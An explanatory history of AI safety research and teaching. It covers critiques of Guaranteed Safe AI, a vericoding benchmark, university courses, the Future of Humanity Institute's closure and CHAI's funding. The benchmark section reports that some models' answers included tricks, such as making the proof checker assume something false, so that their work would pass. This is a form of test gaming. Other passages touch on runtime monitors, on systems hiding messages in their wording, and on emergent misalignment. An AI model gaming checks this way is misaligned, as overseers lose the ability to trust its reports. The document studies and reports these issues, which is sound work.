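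Both critics attacked the most ambitious version of the plan. Tegmark and his co-authors also suggest a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is feasible because the machine only has to compare each order with a list. It would stop someone from ordering a known virus, but not a new one or perhaps a slightly altered version of a known one. In other examples too, a specification precise enough for a proof covers less than people wanted.

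Martinez Suñe, defending the framework, objected that Dickson had wrongly said it promised a failure rate of zero, when it allows a specification to set an acceptable probability of harm. The objection is correct, but it leaves open how to obtain a trustworthy estimate of that probability.

A better reply is that an imprecise model can be useful if it errs on the side of caution. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Suppose a pedestrian stands three metres from a car's path and can run at most three metres a second, so she needs at least a second to reach it. A car that brakes at six metres per second squared can stop within a second from about 22 km/h. At or below that speed, the car is guaranteed to be stationary by the time she reaches its path,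 even though nobody can predict what she will do.

But caution can make a system useless. If the pedestrian stands half a metre from the car's path, the same reasoning limits the car to 3.6 km/h, slower than walking pace. People accept a small risk here because they expect pedestrians on a pavement to stay there, but a model that includes this expectation no longer gives certainty.

For an AI system that talks to people, there may be no cautious limit comparable to a maximum speed. One commenter on the reply asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough for a verifier to prove that a chatbot won't manipulate its users. The co-author answered that such systems should not talk to people directly. A powerful system would work in a sealed environment on problems with exactly one correct answer, and would also have to prove that the answer was the only one. It could then give only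 that answer or none, so it could not hide a message in its choice of wording. This would suit some engineering and mathematics, but very little of what people now use AI for.

Other replies concern what happens after the proof. Engineers can add a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and switches to a simple backup controller when they diverge. In one design, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe in general. This makes the problem much smaller, and the arithmetic about the robot shows why shorter periods help. But the design requires a backup that works, such as a car pulling over and stopping, and there is no equivalent for an AI system that has already sent somebody a dangerous recipe.

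Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This may be true, but it doesn't follow that people could inspect such a model, and they concede in the paper that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AGI. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where they drafted the paper, and they offered him co-authorship. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood settings when they discuss feasibility and general AI when they discuss importance. This is the most damaging criticism of the programme so far, since it applies to the car, the DNA machine and the sealed environment. It doesn't weaken the case for using proofs in settings that really are closed, the largest of which is software.

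### AI-written code with proofs

The group's most direct recent test of this is a benchmark for what it calls "vericoding", in which an AI system gets a formal specification and has to produce a program together with a proof that the program meets it. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a person describes a program in everyday language and the AI system writes something that may contain bugs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications for *A benchmark for vericoding*, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. Eight of the 13 authors, including the first two, worked for the Beneficial AI Foundation, a separate organisation, and the other five, including Tegmark, were at MIT.

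One of the tasks is to add binary numbers. The specification requires only that the output is a string of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. An AI system can use any method as long as it can prove that the method always satisfies these conditions. It usually had five attempts and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

The researchers tested nine language models in Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in much of a proof automatically, while in Lean the writer has to supply more of it.

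| Language | Best single model | Solved by the best model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 18% | 27% |

The paper's headline figures are those in the last column, so they overstate what any one model could do. The models generally wrote the program easily but struggled with the proof. Progress had been quick, though. On an older Dafny test, in which models are given the program and have to write only the proof, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for a single model a little over a year later. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so all these figures are probably out of date.

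Some models' answers also contained tricks to get past the checker, such as a command that makes it assume something false, from which anything can be proved. The researchers blocked the tricks they knew about and found no new ones when they inspected a sample of successful answers by hand.

Among the successful answers they inspected, they found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. If a specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the proof is valid even though the program is useless. Better AI will not automatically remove this problem, because a more capable system is also better at finding the easiest way to satisfy the specification as written. Most of these tasks have solutions of under 100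 lines, which is short enough for a person to read the specification and notice that it allows an empty list.

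## Textbooks and university courses from 2020

Russell's idea of a machine that is unsure what people want has probably reached more students through his textbook than through any research paper. He wrote it with Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. The third edition came out in 2009 and the fourth in April 2020, six months after *Human Compatible*.

### A new definition in the standard textbook

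In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the goal of AI was to create systems that try to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The designers told the system what counted as valuable. In the next edition, Russell and Norvig (2020) dropped the assumption that the system knows what is valuable. The system may be uncertain what the people it works for really want, so it has to learn their objectives and behave sensibly in the meantime.

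Suppose a route planner can choose between a free road that takes 30 minutes and a toll road that takes 20 minutes and costs £5. Under the old definition, the programmer might decide that a passenger's time is worth £1 a minute. The ten minutes saved are then worth £10, so the planner takes the toll road. Under the new definition, the planner might assign equal probability to £1 and 20p a minute. At 20p, the toll road would leave the passenger £3 worse off, so the planner has a reason to ask her first, like the robot in the off-switch game.

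The new definition comes at the start of the book, but the material that develops it is short and scattered:

| Section of the fourth edition | Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Risks and benefits of AI | 3 pages |
| 16.7 | Decisions when preferences are unknown | 4 pages |
| 22.6 | Learning goals from behaviour, including inverse reinforcement learning | 3 pages |

These sections fill about ten of the book's more than 1,100 pages. Assistance games get a few more pages in the chapter on decisions by several agents, and the chapter on ethics has a passage on AI safety. The third edition had already discussed whether AI might end the human race, but in a chapter on philosophy near the end. The fourth edition presents the problem as part of what AI is. But its chapters on search, planning and games still mostly teach methods for reaching a given goal, and many of its other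 changes concern machine learning.

Russell and Norvig list more than 1,400 schools that have used the book, and by 2023 the list had more than 1,500. The book is widely used, but the list is poor evidence of what students learn about safety. Some of the schools may have stopped using the book or may still teach from an older edition. Each of the 28 chapters takes about a week of lectures, so a one-semester course covers roughly half of them. A lecturer who chooses search, logic, probability and machine learning will leave out the section on unknown preferences, even without intending to leave out safety. Students in most of these courses probably read the new definition in the first chapter, but far fewer work through the mathematics behind it.

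*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) is a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who earned his doctorate at Berkeley and directs the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco. It assumes less technical knowledge than his earlier recorded lecture course on safety, which was for people who already knew some machine learning. It includes chapters on safety engineering, machine ethics and governance. A lecturer could build a whole course on it, whereas Russell and Norvig's textbook has enough safety material for perhaps a week or two.

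### From *Superintelligence* to research papers

At least one computer science course studied a popular book in detail before 2020. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (DeChant, 2018) described a Columbia course on the problems AI might cause and what researchers and policymakers could do about them. On Columbia's schedule, students spent four classes on all 15 chapters of *Superintelligence* and also read two writers who doubted that machines would soon improve themselves far beyond human ability. A later class covered the first Berkeley paper on assistance games, and most of the rest of the course dealt with jobs, discrimination, regulation and weapons.

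Princeton took a narrower approach. Elad Hazan taught a graduate seminar on alignment there in autumn 2023 (listed on his page *Teaching*). The seminar left out fairness because other courses already covered it, according to its description, *AI Safety & Alignment*. This division is sensible, but it separates the two groups of researchers that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to bring together. Princeton's later teaching is broader. Joie Zhang, commenting on the forum LessWrong, recommended two courses by Peter Henderson, a technical one on safety and an undergraduate one on AI law and policy that is run like a law school seminar.

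By 2025 several American universities had courses of this kind. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, compared some of them and found that most explained how the models work, then how they fail, and then had students test a system or analyse its failures. The researchers also designed a seven-week course at a science and engineering university in Japan, where they found that teaching leaned more towards ethics and general literacy.

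Some courses are more specialised. For *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) at the University of California, San Diego, the AI company Thinking Machines gave students access to a tool for training models. At Stanford, *How to make a moral agent* (Moore and Gottlieb, 2026) covers whether an AI system can be responsible for what it does and whether it is wrong to lie to ChatGPT.

| University | Course | Department | Term | What students do |
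|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Introduction to AI Safety | Computer science | Autumn 2025 | Read research papers, take weekly quizzes and complete a project |
| Harvard | AI Safety | Computer science | Autumn 2025 | Repeat published experiments and then extend them |
| Princeton | AI Safety & Alignment | Computer science | Spring 2025 | Debate research papers |
| San Diego | Safety in Generative AI | Data science | Autumn 2025 | Adapt models in practical homework and projects |
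| Stanford | How to Make a Moral Agent | Computer science and philosophy | Spring 2026 | Study whether AI systems can be moral agents |
| Shibaura Institute of Technology | Seven-week intensive | Science and engineering graduate programme | 2024 | Plan safety tests in groups, without programming |

Oxford's teaching has also moved towards engineers. In October 2025, eighteen months after Bostrom's institute closed, Barez (2025) offered *AI Safety and Alignment*, a five-day course in the university's Information Engineering Building, with Yoshua Bengio among the guest lecturers. Cambridge's master's courses approach AI mainly through ethics. MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025), a course on threats to civilisation, gave one class to "transformative AI" alongside classes on nuclear weapons, biology and climate. MIT students could also apply for the Harvard course.

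### What happens in the Harvard and Stanford courses

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, asked for advice on LessWrong before designing his course. In *Call for suggestions*, he wrote that he wanted to cover everything from malfunctions and surveillance to loss of control, and to learn from aviation, drug safety and other fields. According to Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), applicants had to complete a first assignment to enter the course. They had to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

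Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form and fewer than 70 took the course. For the midterm, students reproduced a result from one of five papers with a small twist, such as trying it on a different model. They then wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Rinberg likes this format because reproductions are hard to do but fairly easy to mark. He also thinks universities can do useful research this way, because many safety researchers report that a method worked without finding out when it stops working.

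Thirty-five students gave the course an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). The comparison is somewhat favourable to the course because its students had applied for their places and mostly worked at graduate level. They complained mainly about organisation, especially that final projects began only a month before the deadline. Some also wanted more opportunity to challenge the guest speakers.

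Many of those speakers came from AI companies, and Barak (2025) disclosed in *CS 2881R* that he also works for OpenAI. He invited students to raise any concerns with him or the university, and wrote that he would be pleased if they went on to work on safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors. One reader of Rinberg's post worried that courses so close to a company would focus on short-term harms and neglect the danger of AI systems that improve themselves. The syllabus does cover that danger in one class, and deceptive models in another. But a class on a danger can still take the companies' plans for granted, and the students who wanted harder questions for the speakers may have noticed this.

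The published Harvard syllabus lists no popular books on AI risk, although some weeks had no reading list. It does include papers from the university centres. The class on deception included Berkeley's "Inverse Reward Design" and TruthfulQA, which came partly from Oxford. Stanford's course also relies mainly on technical papers. Stanford lists its creator, Max Lamparth, as a postdoctoral fellow, so the course may depend on someone in a temporary post. The course staff write that white men in rich countries have written much of the literature on existential risk, and that they deliberately chose work by a wider range of scholars (Stanford, 2025). All six authors fit the description of white men in rich countries, but the staff don't name them.

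A simpler explanation for the missing books is that students had begun to experiment on AI models. In 2018 a class could do little about superintelligent machines except argue about whether anyone would build one, and Bostrom's book was a good basis for that argument. By 2025 students could make a model misbehave on a rented computer and study the result for less than the $500 that Harvard allowed each final project. All six books came out before companies released the chatbots these students were testing. Recent papers suit that work better, but a reading list of them leaves less time for Bostrom's question of whether people would get a second chance if they lost control of a superintelligent machine.

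### Reading groups and BlueDot Impact

Many more people have studied the subject outside degree programmes. BlueDot Impact, now the largest provider of such courses, grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021. Its students discuss set readings in small online groups. It also teaches AI governance and biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks.

| Year | People BlueDot says took part or trained |
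|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 |
| 2023 | 900 |
| 2024 | 3,500 |
| Total since 2022, as of 2026 | More than 10,000 |

The first three years add up to 4,800, so more than half of the total came in 2025 and 2026, after BlueDot began to run its courses every month. These are BlueDot's own figures, and they don't show how many people finished a course or took more than one. BlueDot has raised $71 million and moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Even 900 would be less than a tenth of them, and some would have found such work anyway. Such a course can introduce thousands of people to the subject, but it gives them much less practice than a semester of repeating experiments.

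Cambridge's effective altruism group wrote the *AGI Safety Fundamentals* syllabus, which spread to other student groups. One adapted version, the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, begins with online essays and lists a summary of Drexler's report on AI services as optional reading. CUEA, another student group, opened its syllabus with warnings by Stephen Hawking and Alan Turing, followed by a sentence from *Human Compatible*.

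MIT's student group, MAIA, runs an eight-week reading course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), that requires no work between meetings. At Brown, BAIST (2025) offered an AI policy programme with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week, which aimed to prepare members to start a career in the field. Berkeley's introductory course on AI safety is also student-led, but adds two or three small projects.

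A European network uses a grant to run *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, which gives local groups materials and organisational help. In a comment on Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited academics who wanted to copy the Harvard seminar to get in touch, and said the organisation might help with administrative costs. These costs are small for a donor that has spent millions on research centres, because the university already pays the professor.

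The Berkeley centre's bibliography also reaches people who study alone. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, once kept its own reading list for undergraduates, but its *AI safety syllabus* now recommends the centre's bibliography instead because it is more complete and up to date.

### How many programmes teach it

Nobody seems to have counted how many computer science programmes teach AI safety. The closest figures come from *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), for which Muzny, Ithier and colleagues searched the websites of 569 American institutions. Together these institutions produce 86 per cent of the country's computer science graduates, and by April 2026, 249 of them had at least one undergraduate AI programme. The researchers also examined the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors whose details were public.

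| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78% |
| Ethics or responsible AI | 38% | 24% |

Of the 66 majors, 25 required an ethics course. This figure doesn't show how many taught AI safety, because the researchers had no separate category for safety or alignment. An ethics course may deal entirely with privacy and discrimination, while a general AI course that uses Russell and Norvig may include a week on unknown preferences. The count also covers only required courses, so it would miss an optional one like Stanford's, which students can take as part of an ordinary computer science degree. It also omits most AI students. Muzny and colleagues cite an earlier count of only 104 people who graduated with an American bachelor's degree in AI in 2023, although the number has probably grown since.

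Professional guidelines have changed more clearly. The main American computing societies recommend what a computer science degree should contain about once a decade. In 2013 they reserved none of the core teaching hours for AI. In the 2023 version they recommended 12 hours out of 270, shared among five subjects, one of which is AI's applications and effects on society. If a department divided the time equally, each subject would get less than two and a half hours, or about two lectures. The guidelines are advisory, and Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university adopting them in full.

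## How the Future of Humanity Institute closed, 2018 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, closed in 2024, more than a year before Harvard and Stanford taught their AI safety courses in autumn 2025. In 2018 the institute had received what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and it closed with a large part of it unspent.

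### Money the institute could not spend

Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than five times what the Oxford Martin School had provided by 2014. The new money came with few conditions, whereas the reinsurance company Amlin had paid for research into the risk models that insurers share. Researchers could now set up their own teams inside the institute, including one on biological threats.

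The institute had difficulty hiring because the philosophy faculty controlled appointments. Sandberg writes that the faculty had limited administrative capacity to hire and later froze hiring, which left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent. He does not give the amount. An anonymous commenter in the online discussion of his report estimated that £10 million or more was unspent in 2020, but this seems to be a guess based on the report.

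Several former staff told Ough that the institute's relations with the faculty worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018. The chair declined to comment. In 2019 people at the institute used their usual methods to assess the risks to its existence, listing them in a shared document where colleagues could vote on each suggestion. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, reports that many of them predicted administrative trouble, and some specifically predicted a hiring freeze. Ten people voted for the risk that too much of the institute's work would stay in private documents and have no wider effect, which seems to have happened to the list itself.

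### Friction over grants, hiring and rules

Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate, had joined as a volunteer doing office work and became an administrator. After a donor and the university had approved one small grant, he had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached the institute's account within the faculty. At five minutes an email, that would take more than three working days. Colleagues jokingly adopted this amount of work as a unit of effort called "the Oxford".

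The delays mattered more during the pandemic. In 2020 the institute's researchers set up a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, which advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to extend the forecasts several months ahead and to the whole world, partly to warn of a second wave. He was offered philanthropic funding, some of which would have paid for software engineers from outside the university, but accepting it proved too difficult administratively and the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that academic grant processing was too slow for such a crisis, and he came to worry that it would also be too slow for other risks the institute studied. Nobody can say how much the expanded forecasts would have helped, since governments would also have had to act on them.

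Bostrom had a philosophical reason, as well as the ordinary one, to dislike administrative delays. In a 2003 paper, he argued that the future could contain so many worthwhile lives that even a short delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss.

The faculty had complaints of its own. Institute staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. These complaints were trivial, but the institute already had a reputation for being difficult to deal with.

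The institute's own administrators dealt with the pressure by working harder. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs there, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Flynn called her and her colleagues heroes but warned others not to copy them, because the work had damaged their health, family lives and sometimes careers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had disliked this culture when he was the institute's administrator, before he moved to Cambridge. He thought managers should have fixed the arrangement that made such absurd hours necessary instead of praising people for working them.

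### The freeze and the resignation letter

In 2020 the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money. The institute's closing statement gives only the year, but Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says it shocked the staff. The staff sometimes negotiated exceptions. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who did not work there, wrote in the discussion of Sandberg's report that a ban on fundraising sounded "extremely unusual" and that he hoped the reasons would be made public.

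A hiring freeze does far more damage to an institute on short contracts than to an ordinary department. If 40 people have contracts that last two and a half years on average, and 30 per cent get an extension, which is Sandberg's rough estimate for the institute, about 16 contracts end in the first year and 11 people leave. Another eight leave in the second year, and 21 remain. A philosophy department with permanent lecturers might lose one or two people to retirement over the same period. Sandberg wrote in a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that the high turnover "really bit us once we could not hire". By June 2022, when Singh left, the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

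Meanwhile, the institute's influence outside Oxford was growing. In 2021 its researchers helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations. But the institute's best-known recent work came from people it had hired before the freeze, and it could not replace them as they left. The AI governance team also became independent in 2021.

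The institute tried to gain more freedom by asking Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to raise the matter with the university's vice-chancellor. According to former staff, the request was badly received. The institute presumably thought such a large donor would have influence, but the university may have resented a donor's advice on how to run one of its departments.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to spend time communicating with staff, and put his own research before the institute's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but had "set us back administratively by about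 a year", and he blamed the effective altruism movement's habit of extreme openness. Cotton-Barratt said he had hoped the letter would help the institute improve.

The letter is the most useful piece of evidence about the institute's management, because its author admired Bostrom and wrote it while the institute could still have changed. It doesn't show what the faculty thought. The freeze had been in place for months by the time the letter reached them.

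In 2021 the institute moved out of the building it had long shared with other university centres and into one with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and similar organisations. The move suited the research but probably made the institute look even less like part of a philosophy faculty. Its staff saw less of one another, and seminars became rarer. In 2022 they lost the ability to update their own website.

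### The 1996 email

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had planned large gifts to causes like the institute's, collapsed in November 2022. On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996, aged 23, to a mailing list for people interested in radically extending human abilities. In a discussion about offensive ways of speaking, he had written that black people were "more stupid than whites" and that he thought this was true. He added that he did not dislike black people, but that most listeners would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to make the point. By his account, he apologised on the list within a day.

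Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared the institute's outlook and later became one of its fiercest critics, had found the email. Bostrom learned that it was about to come out and released it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter. In the apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care could lead to differences in people's abilities, and that he was not an expert on whether genes played any part. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, had its roots in eugenics. Some of the institute's staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive.

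The university suspended Bostrom and investigated him, and during the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or work for the institute. Staff who asked the university about their future got no answer, because such questions were a matter for the director, Bostrom. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. When he returned to work after months away, the institute had lost most of its researchers.

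### The last months

Senior staff discussed several options during these years. Bostrom could keep control of research and hand management to a chief executive. The institute could join one of Oxford's colleges, or leave the university as the governance team had done. Staff valued the Oxford name, which was a reason to stay. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. They suspected the philosophers of blocking that move, but there is no public evidence of this.

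Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Leaving Oxford then would have been easier than in 2023, since the institute still had its researchers and its donors were enthusiastic. But it might have lost more than its name. Open Philanthropy had given its grants to a university institute, and it is unclear whether the staff could have taken the unspent money with them.

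In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned from a university IT worker in March 2024 that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom, who was writing in the Alps, felt relieved because he had expected the faculty to let it fade away slowly. Ord organised an evening in an Oxford pub for the remaining staff and their friends, gave a eulogy there, and then put the closing statement on the website.

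### Three explanations

Most former staff who have spoken publicly hold the faculty responsible. Flynn wrote that the institute "died because Oxford killed it", after a years-long struggle. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Everyone Ough interviewed from the institute believed that the faculty had designed the freeze and the accompanying measures to throttle its work. The institute had money, applicants and growing influence when the faculty stopped it from hiring, and it never recovered, which supports part of this account. However, it doesn't establish why the faculty acted, and people who lost their jobs are not the best judges of the faculty's motives.

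Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the institute for four years, thinks the largest cause was Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty. He wrote that the institute had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", but that both sides contributed to the breakdown. He says he partly repaired relations with the faculty and the Martin School while he was there, at least for a time, which suggests that a more diplomatic institute could have stayed on better terms with them. His experience dates from well before the freeze, so he is a better source on how the bad feeling began than on the decisions of 2020 and 2023. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political environment.

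The two explanations overlap more than their supporters' language suggests. In a section of his own report on the institute's failures, Sandberg admits that it "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He also says it kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. In his essay, he compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes for unusual fish, and the institute to a fish that outgrew its hole.

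Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that closing it had been a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom reports that the university told him it closed the institute because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it. He says he also asked about the email, and the university told him it had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

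This reason is plausible but incomplete. According to Ough, the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. A small office that normally appoints a few lecturers a year would have struggled with dozens of short contracts, foreign visitors and unusual grants. But if both sides had wanted more administrators, part of a £13.3 million gift could presumably have paid for them. Nobody has explained why this did not happen.

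Some observers ask why a university would give up an institute that brought in money and fame. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, one commenter said the institute's list of key papers might look short to a philosophy faculty after nearly two decades, however widely its ideas had spread. Cotton-Barratt thought the institute had gained prestige from Oxford in its early years and would have given back more than it received. Both could be right, because a faculty that judges work by papers in philosophy journals would not have counted much of what the institute gave back. Another commenter, in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, sympathised with Oxford and argued that the institute had begun to mix research with activism, citing its proposal for a national institute for biological security. A reply said that social scientists often publish policy proposals, many of them more controversial.

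### What the evidence leaves open

The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. Someone who had advised on a review of the institute's place in Oxford said in the same discussion that relations were already "highly dysfunctional" before the scandal. It is less clear whether the email affected the decision not to renew contracts, which the faculty made within months of the investigation ending. The denial that it did is public only through Bostrom, who has every reason to welcome it. The university had also just cleared him, so it would have found it awkward to say anything else. The scandal could have lost the institute its remaining supporters in Oxford without being given as a reason.

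The largest gap in the public record is why the faculty imposed the freeze. No member of the faculty has publicly explained it, and the university has published no correspondence or minutes. Almost everything known about the dispute comes from people who worked at the institute or admired it. The faculty may have tried for years to get the institute to follow ordinary rules, or some philosophers may simply have disliked it.

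No one can test whether better management would have saved the institute. The Global Priorities Institute, a newer centre with close links to effective altruism, outlasted it in the same faculty, so the faculty was not hostile to every such centre. But the newer centre's research was also more conventional, so the comparison doesn't show whether good relations or publishing work that philosophers recognise made the difference. At the pub Ord called the closure "over-determined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. That seems the safest judgement, though the freeze explains the timing better than the other causes do. Because the institute's contracts were short, a long enough freeze would have emptied it without any further decision.

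### What Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg did next

Bostrom did not look for another university post, and told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if superintelligent AI turned out well. He said the book did not mean he had become more optimistic about the risks. It might be his last, because books take years and he thinks advanced AI is too close for projects of that length. His website that spring listed him as principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company registered in August 2023, the month the university cleared him. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions could affect humanity's long-term future, which had been one of the institute's main subjects. The registration date suggests that somebody close to him was preparing for life outside Oxford before the faculty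 announced its decision on the contracts.

Ord stayed in Oxford. In November 2024 Ough described him as working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, the institute's first funder. By 2025 Ord had joined Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought has no connection with the university. It also employs William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, and Fin Moorhouse, Ord's former assistant at the institute.

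Sandberg kept his home in Oxford and moved his research to Stockholm, to the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research at the Institute for Futures Studies, an academic institute that is not part of a university. He hoped that Mimir could become "something akin to FHI for all of northern Europe". Unnatural Selection's *Neurotech*, an undated podcast page, also lists him there, working on rare but catastrophic risks, human enhancement and the very distant future. In his essay on the closure he wrote that he was no longer sure modern academia was the best place for his kind of research. He also criticised FHI for sharing too uniform a picture of the world, and wanted several successors that disagreed with one another.

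Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people to flourish. Ough assumes that the lab replaced the institute, although Oxford has not said so. The lab's staff were all new, and it drew much more than the institute had on classical philosophy, a subject the faculty already knew how to hire for.

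## Donors and academic legitimacy, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, whose money the Oxford institute could not spend, also funded most of the work at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. In 2021 it renewed its founding grant to CHAI for more than twice the original amount. The money let the centre grow, but critics were beginning to ask whether a field funded by a few rich people could judge its own importance fairly.

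### How much of Berkeley's money came from one donor

Open Philanthropy recommended $11,955,246 over five years for the centre to expand its research and train more students. The money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, dates the award to January 2021. The renewal was worth about $2.4 million a year, twice as much as the first grant but a third of the $7 million a year Russell had once thought the centre could use.

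The same donor also paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the outside charity that employs Russell's assistant, to help the centre.

| Award | Amount | Paid to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | The university | Launch of the centre |
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI | Contractors and part-time staff to assist the centre |
| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | The university | Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers |
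| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | The university | Renewal, including an increase in April 2024 |
| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 over two years | BERI | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

The 2017 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017), and the 2019 figure from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). Open Philanthropy initially offered $500,000 for the internship grant, which had roughly doubled by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which compiles grant records.

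Russell's centre does not publish a full breakdown of its income. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's gifts up to June 2022 at more than $17.1 million. By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had given more than $120,000. On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 95 per cent. If we add the grants Russell already held in 2016, from the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, its share falls to about 85 per cent. Both estimates include money promised but not yet paid, and exclude the professors' salaries, which their universities pay.

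Subtracting the first grant and the 2019 supplement from the EA Forum total leaves about $11.35 million for the renewal, so Open Philanthropy's 2024 increase seems to have been only roughly $600,000.

Small gifts could not change this balance. In spring 2021 the centre thanked Founders Pledge for $2,330 and its online donors for $17,746, according to CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021). Together these gifts equalled about three days of funding under the renewal. The second-largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not very independent either, so its support did not provide an independent opinion of the centre. CHAI (2020) reported $799,000 from the fund, slightly more than the EA Forum total, plus $247,000 for BERI's work with the centre. The fund's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Andrew Critch, a part-time scientist at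 the Berkeley centre, also supports the fund and BERI, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Nothing suggests that anyone misused these positions.

The renewal's five years ended around January 2026, and no grant of similar size is known to have followed. Some of the money may have been unspent, since the centre held its usual workshop that June. The donor had also begun to fund other Berkeley groups directly. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) links to later grants of $2,587,634 for computing in Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory and $775,000 for Anca Dragan's, which studies how robots work with people. These grants spread the donor's money across more professors but did not make the university less reliant on the donor.

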